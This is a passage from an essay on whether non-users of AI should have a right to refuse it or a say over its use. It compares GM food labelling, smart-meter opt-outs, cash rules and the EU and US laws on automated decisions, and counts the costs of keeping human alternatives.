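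European rules made it easier for people to avoid GM food. UK Parliament's *GM Crops in the UK* (2004) describes the rules, which took effect that April. Food companies had to label any ingredient made from a GM crop, even an oil in which no test could detect the altered genes, so each business in the supply chain had to keep records of where its ingredients came from. Conventional food needed a GM label if accidental mixing brought its GM content to 0.9% or more.

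Beckett also proposed a legally binding code of practice that would make GM farmers keep their crops separate enough for their neighbours' crops to stay under 0.9% GM content. She wanted the GM industry to fund any compensation for farmers who lost money through contamination. Organic certifiers used a limit of 0.1%, about the lowest level that tests could detect. The government left open whether organic crops should have a lower threshold than others.

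These rules let people avoid GM food without having to prove it was dangerous, and let others eat it. But shops didn't have to label meat from animals that had eaten GM feed, or the many vegetarian cheeses made with a GM processing aid, so someone who thought she avoided GM technology altogether was probably mistaken.

The comparison with AI works for things people buy. A shopper who wants a picture made by a human could use a label, just as a shopper who wants GM-free bread can. The comparison fails for decisions that institutions make about people. Someone who claims housing aid can't take the claim to another county, and a label showing that software was used to refuse it wouldn't get them the money.

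### Proof of harm and organisation

| Case | Could non-adopters show harm to themselves? | Were they organised? | What they got | It would be a precedent for AI if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cars | Yes, in thousands of deaths a year | Hardly | Crosswalks, and blame for stepping outside them | AI made a shared place or service unsafe for non-users, and officials told them to adapt |
| Tobacco | Not at first, then convincingly | Yes, from the early 1970s | Separate areas, then bans | Exposure to others' AI use measurably harmed non-users, and keeping apart didn't protect them |
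| Guns | Yes, though who is at risk is disputed | Yes, but less effectively than owners | Few new federal limits | A committed minority of users treated access as a right and voted on it |
| GM food | Organic farmers could, shoppers mostly couldn't | Yes, through campaign groups and retailers | Labels and separation | People could identify AI products and buy something else |

Proof of harm evidently wasn't enough to win protection. Pedestrians had the clearest proof but lost free use of the street, while British shoppers had little proof that GM food was harmful and still got a detailed labelling system. How well each group was organised fits the results better, but four famous cases can't establish a rule. The groups also differed in how much they asked of other people. Labelling a tin of tomatoes is a much smaller burden on a manufacturer than a device limiting a car's speed would have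 been on a motorist.

Whether the share of users is growing or shrinking may also matter. Smokers were a shrinking share of American adults when the smoking bans came, while drivers were a growing share when Los Angeles restricted pedestrians. Most surveys suggest that AI use is growing, so non-users may find it easier to get protection into law now than in ten years.

Non-users of AI have no organisation of their own, but some groups that include many of them are organised, such as illustrators, musicians and people who live near proposed data centres. British musicians have already helped to change ministers' minds about copyright. On the other side, investors and executives in the AI industry launched a campaign fund called Leading the Future in August 2025, with over $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. It resembles motordom more than the NRA, because it started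 with companies' money rather than millions of committed users.

People who claim benefits are in the weakest position. They can suffer serious harm, as pedestrians can, but they seldom have a lobby and, unlike pedestrians, may struggle to show what happened to them. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government assumed that people had earned the same amount every fortnight of the year, so it demanded money from many who owed nothing. The scheme ran for years despite their complaints. Then Deanna Amato, one of the people pursued, took the government to court with help from legal aid lawyers. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful, and it later refunded hundreds of thousands of other people.

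## Whether a right to refuse AI can replace a say

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways of responding to something you dislike. Exit means leaving, and voice means trying to change things by complaining, voting, protesting or suing. British shoppers who disliked GM food could use exit by buying something else. Deanna Amato couldn't switch to another government, so she used voice by taking the Australian government to court.

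On one argument, non-users need less weight in decisions about other people's use of AI if a right to refuse it lets them live without it. If a woman can always have a caseworker decide her application for housing aid, it is less obvious why she should also help decide whether her neighbours may have software decide theirs. The government could give each group what it wants instead of letting one outvote the other.

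The argument that a right to refuse AI can replace a say is convincing for some decisions. A retired man who disapproves of AI companions can choose not to have one, and his life goes on as before. But the argument works more generally only if non-users can avoid AI without losing much and other people's use of AI doesn't affect them.

It also assumes that exit doesn't harm those who stay, which Hirschman doubted. Nigeria's railways, which carried peanuts about 800 miles from the north to the ports, gave poor service even though lorries competed with them. Hirschman argued that the railways had little incentive to improve because the customers most likely to demand better service had switched to lorries, and public money protected the railways from the loss of revenue.

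The same could happen with housing software. If the most confident applicants all ask for a caseworker, the people left with the software will be those least likely to notice its mistakes or challenge them. Opting out can also strengthen complaints, since if a third of applicants avoid the software, the county has a reason to find out why. But this requires someone to count the requests, and the department that chose the software has to care why people are making them.

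### Support for a right to a human

Most Americans want a legal right to deal with a person instead of an algorithm. Johns Hopkins University researchers surveyed 2,122 US adults about such a right in April and May 2026. According to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support* (2026), 79% supported it in medical and mental health care and in cases where an AI "decides against you", 76% in legal proceedings, 74% in education and essential services, and 73% in government.

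Both regular users of AI and novices supported the right to a human, so it is not a special favour to non-users. Christopher Honey, one of the researchers, said the team was surprised that daily users and people with a positive view of AI also wanted regulation. The right also fits the Rutgers University survey, in which fewer than one in ten adults would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on hiring, loans, college admission or parole.

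People can want a right without expecting to use it, and support might be lower if the right meant longer waits or higher taxes. But the majority is so large that it would still be a majority if many supporters changed their minds.

### What European law lets people refuse

The closest thing to a general right to refuse AI is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. As Barczentewicz (2026) explains in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, the EU's highest court treated this right as a prohibition in principle in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It therefore protects people even if they don't object. The court also held that a credit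 score can itself be the automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

Despite the prohibition, an organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can still insist on human intervention and contest the result. A law that authorises full automation must include suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't specify that human intervention must be one of them. Benefits agencies are the most likely to rely on such laws, so the right to human intervention is least certain for benefit claimants, who may need it most.

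Article 22 also doesn't cover decisions in which software only advises. If a caseworker seriously considers a claim after reading the software's recommendation, the decision isn't solely automated, and the claimant can't demand that the caseworker ignore the recommendation.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting the article as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Barczentewicz, who favours looser rules, thought the most useful change was a clarification that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. The draft that member states were discussing in May 2026 restored the wording about a right not to be subject to automated decisions and moved the clarification to the explanatory text,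 which isn't binding.

Article 22 hasn't changed yet. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but talks can't start until the European Parliament has a position too. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German report on the agreement, forecasts Parliament's position for February 2027. Britain has already loosened its own version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits most fully automated decisions if people can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the outcome.

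The EU's AI Act gives people information about AI but no right to refuse it. Since August 2026, companies have had to make sure people know they are talking to a chatbot unless it is obvious. Organisations that use high-risk systems to make or help make decisions about people will have to tell those people. Article 86 gives anyone seriously affected by such a decision a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions in which a human took part, so it applies more widely than Article 22 of the GDPR, though a recital reproduced on Springlex refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output.

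A claimant who reads such an explanation may find a mistake to appeal against, but the explanation doesn't let her stop the software from being used on her next application.

These duties have also been delayed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed most rules for high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and credit from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed the rules that define a high-risk system but not Article 86 itself, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on the right to an explanation before then. Systems already in use by that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, except that public authorities have until August 2030 to make theirs comply. If a benefits agency uses its existing software to turn someone down next spring, that person may wait more than three years for a right to know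 what part the software played.

### What American law lets people refuse

No general federal law lets Americans refuse AI. The Biden administration came closest in 2024, when it issued rules for federal agencies to let people opt out of AI in favour of a human where practicable. The Trump administration replaced those rules in April 2025. It dropped the opt-out but still expects agencies to offer human review and an appeal, when appropriate, to people harmed by "high-impact" AI. Neither set of rules bound counties or private companies.

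Older laws that don't mention AI sometimes help more. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that rejects an application must give its main reasons, whether a person or a program made the decision. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing with an impartial official before cutting off their payments. A recipient can use the hearing to challenge the software's conclusion, but she can't stop the state from using the software. The ruling also gives less protection to first-time applicants.

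State and city rules cover more situations, with large gaps.

| Rule | What a person can do | What she can't do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California privacy rules, from January 2027 | Opt out when a larger business lets software replace human judgement on loans, housing, jobs, education or health care | Insist on opting out if the business offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision |
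| Privacy laws in more than a dozen other states | Opt out of companies' profiling for important decisions | Use the right against a government agency or, in most of these states, an employer |
| Illinois law on video interviews | Withhold consent to AI analysis of a recorded job interview | Make the employer assess her in some other way |
| New York City law on hiring software | Ask for an alternative selection process | Make the employer provide one |
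| California law on health insurance | Rely on a licensed clinician to decide whether treatment is medically necessary | Stop the insurer from using AI elsewhere |

An applicant in Illinois who withholds consent may lose the chance at the job. California's insurance rule, unlike the others, puts the duty on the insurer, so it protects patients equally whether or not they have heard of it. That makes it a better model for people who know little about AI than any form they would have to find and fill in.

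None of these state rules would help the woman applying to her county for housing aid, because the privacy laws don't apply to government and the rest apply to employers and insurers. If she lived in Germany, Article 22 would protect her unless a statute had authorised the software. Colorado passed a law in 2024 with a broader right to appeal to a human, where technically feasible, but the legislature postponed it before it took effect.

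### Smart meters, cash and paper letters

Electricity companies offer a well-documented test of refusal. Smart meters send readings by radio, so nobody has to visit the house. Some Californians objected because they feared for their privacy or their health, and in 2012 the state's utilities commission let customers of Pacific Gas and Electric keep or get back an analogue meter. They had to pay $75 at the start and $10 a month, which the commission later limited to three years. The full price of refusing was therefore

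75 + 36 × 10 = $435

or $190 for customers on low incomes, who paid $10 and then $5 a month. The fees didn't cover the whole cost of separate meters and visits, so other residential customers paid the rest. About 1% of customers or fewer opted out.

Vermont passed a law the same year that banned its utilities from charging customers for refusing, and a few per cent of customers refused. The two states differ in other ways, but California's fee probably deterred some customers. The low refusal rate in California is therefore poor evidence that the other 99% were content.

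The commission also refused to let whole towns or apartment buildings opt out together. A tenant worried about radio signals could pay to replace her own meter and still sleep on the other side of the wall from a dozen of her neighbours' meters. Scientists found little reason to share her worry, but if she had been right, replacing her meter would have protected her from only one of the thirteen.

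Shops bear most of the cost of keeping cash as an alternative to cards. New Jersey and Philadelphia banned most cashless shops in 2019, and New York City followed in 2020. Supporters argued that cashless shops excluded people without bank accounts, who are mostly poor. The salad chain Sweetgreen went back to taking cash, and Amazon began accepting it in its cashierless shops. Shops have to pay staff to count the money and take it to the bank, and presumably pass some of the cost on to customers who use cards.

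Cash has survived, but its share of Americans' payments fell from 31% in 2016 to 14% in 2024, according to Federal Reserve surveys. Sweden shows how an alternative can exist without being much use. A 2021 law made its largest banks keep providing cash but left shops free to refuse it. Norway strengthened its rules for shops in October 2024, so customers can pay cash in most staffed shops.

Denmark has gone furthest in moving public services online. Since 2014, everyone aged 15 or over has had to receive official letters in a digital mailbox unless they are exempt, for example because of a disability or having no computer at home. By 2025, around 270,000 people still relied on paper, roughly one in twenty of those covered. People sent so few letters that the price of sending an ordinary one reached 29 kroner, about $4, and the national postal company stopped delivering letters at the end of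 2025. Exempt Danes still have a right to paper letters, but they now depend on a private company finding it worthwhile to deliver them.

An alternative can also be cheap. When the US government moved to end paper cheques in 2025, about half a million people still received Social Security that way. According to the Social Security Administration, a cheque cost about 50 cents to issue and an electronic payment less than 15. For twelve payments a year, the extra cost was about

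500,000 × 12 × $0.35 = $2.1 million

which is tiny for a programme that pays out well over a trillion dollars a year, although stolen and lost cheques add to it. The agency kept cheques for people with no other way to receive their money.

### Why a right to refuse may go unused

People can't refuse AI if they don't know it is being used. AARP, an American organisation for older people, cites a 2026 survey in which 81% of physicians were using AI in their work. AARP itself found that only 9% of adults aged 50 and over said a provider had ever explained that AI was part of their care. Some of those physicians use AI only to summarise research, which hardly needs to be disclosed. But in Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), 72% of adults said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell them when AI is used in their care.

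Delay can make the right to refuse AI worthless even to someone who knows about it. Suppose housing aid is worth $6,000 to someone with a valid claim, and the software rejects 10% of valid claims while caseworkers reject 5%. Choosing a caseworker is then worth 0.05 × $6,000 = $300 to her on average. But if the software answers in two days and a caseworker takes eight weeks, during which she pays $100 a week more in rent than she can afford, waiting costs her $800. She will choose the software. Her county may then report that claimants prefer the software, even though claimants like her chose it only to avoid the wait.

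Refusal can also attract suspicion. An employer may assume that an applicant who won't consent to AI analysis has something to hide, or is merely difficult. A fraud investigator might look more closely at claimants who asked for a caseworker. The risk is greatest when few people refuse, because refusal is then more noticeable.

Human review may not be much of an alternative either. A reviewer who has four minutes for each case and must justify every disagreement with the software to her manager will seldom disagree. California's rule that the reviewer must have authority to change the decision is a sensible minimum. It would help more if agencies also published how often reviewers changed decisions.

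### What refusing cannot reach

Even if refusing AI were free, quick and socially acceptable, a right to refuse would protect people only from AI that is applied to them. An illustrator can decline to use an image generator and still lose a client who starts using one.

Electricity prices are easier to put a number on. PJM, which runs the power grid for all or part of 13 American states and Washington, DC, holds auctions to make sure it will have enough generating capacity. Its independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the cost of the auction for 2025–26, or 63%, to existing and expected demand from data centres. Spread over the 67 million people in the region, that is

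$9.3 billion / 67 million ≈ $139 each

Businesses pay part of this, and data centres do much more than run AI, so a household's actual bill for other people's chatbot use is smaller. But a household that has never used a chatbot pays on the same terms as its neighbours.

A right to refuse AI doesn't protect people from faked images of themselves, because nobody asks them first. EU legislators dealt with this by restricting companies. Since 2 December 2026, Regulation 2026/1744 has forbidden them to sell AI systems meant for making realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or systems that foreseeably make such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The ban protects people who have never used AI, and they don't have to do anything to benefit.

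Europeans have only a limited right to refuse the use of their personal data in AI training. According to KIberblick, the position that EU member states agreed in October would state explicitly that companies may process personal data to develop AI on the basis of their legitimate interests, without asking for consent. Many companies already do so. Europeans can object under existing law, but a company may continue if it shows compelling grounds. The Commission's original proposal included an unconditional right to object, which the May draft removed. To object, someone who posted restaurant reviews years ago would have to find out which companies used them and write to each one.

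People cannot escape catastrophic risks by refusing to use AI. Nobody can opt out of an epidemic that an AI model helped to start, so someone who thinks the risk is too high can only try to influence whether a company may release the model.

So the argument from exit applies only in some cases. It gives a fairly good reason to discount the retired man's wish to ban AI companions, at least if he objects only because he finds them distasteful. It gives a weaker reason to discount the housing claimant's views, since she may be able to opt out only slowly or not at all. It gives no reason to discount anyone's views on data centres or dangerous models.

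### The cost to everyone else

Keeping a human alternative also costs money, much of it paid by people who never use it. An office must pay rent and salaries however many people come. Suppose a county's housing counter costs $300,000 a year. With 30,000 visits, each costs $10. If nine in ten visitors switch to the software, each remaining visit costs $100, and a taxpayer who applied from her phone might reasonably ask why the money isn't going into housing aid.

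The cost of a right to refuse AI is also hard to predict, so hospitals can't easily plan for it. HealthDay's *Americans may be losing trust for AI in health care* (2026) reports that 42% of Americans were open to AI in their own care, down from 52% in 2024. If everyone else refused it, hospitals would have to provide AI-free care for more than half their patients. If patients refused AI at the rate Californians refused smart meters, the share would be about 1%.

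Some uses of AI can't be separated person by person. If a hospital schedules its operating theatres with AI, someone has to redo part of the schedule by hand to leave one patient out, which may delay other people's operations. Human decisions can also be worse. If caseworkers are less consistent than the software, or harsher to some groups, a claimant who insists on a human decision may be hurting herself. That is her choice to make, but refusing AI is harder to defend when it takes up a doctor's time that another patient needed.

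These are good reasons to limit a right to refuse, but not to abandon it. Users benefit from having an alternative if the software breaks down or gets their own case wrong, much as people benefit from insurance they never claim on. Daily users' support in the Johns Hopkins survey suggests that many of them agree.

A right to human review after a refusal would also cost much less than offering a caseworker to everyone. If software handles 10,000 applications and refuses 2,000, and half of those people ask for a review, caseworkers have 1,000 cases to consider. At two hours each and $50 an hour, the reviews would cost $100,000, compared with $1 million if caseworkers decided every application. A county could pay for that more easily, and still let people with a strong reason ask for a caseworker from the start. But the 1,000 who don't ask for a review may include many who were wrongly refused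 and didn't know what to do about it.

Someone also has to create a right to refuse, and that can itself depend on people having a say, as it did with smart meters in the Netherlands. In 2009, the Dutch government wanted to make the meters compulsory and refusing one an offence. Privacy campaigners objected, the Senate would not pass the bill, and the government rewrote it so that households could refuse.

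People who refuse AI may need a say again to keep the alternative, because its cost per person rises as others stop using it. A council looking for savings will be most tempted to close its housing counter when few residents still use it, and those few will mostly be old, poor or ill. If they had given up their say over the software in exchange for the counter, they would have no say over the counter's closure either.
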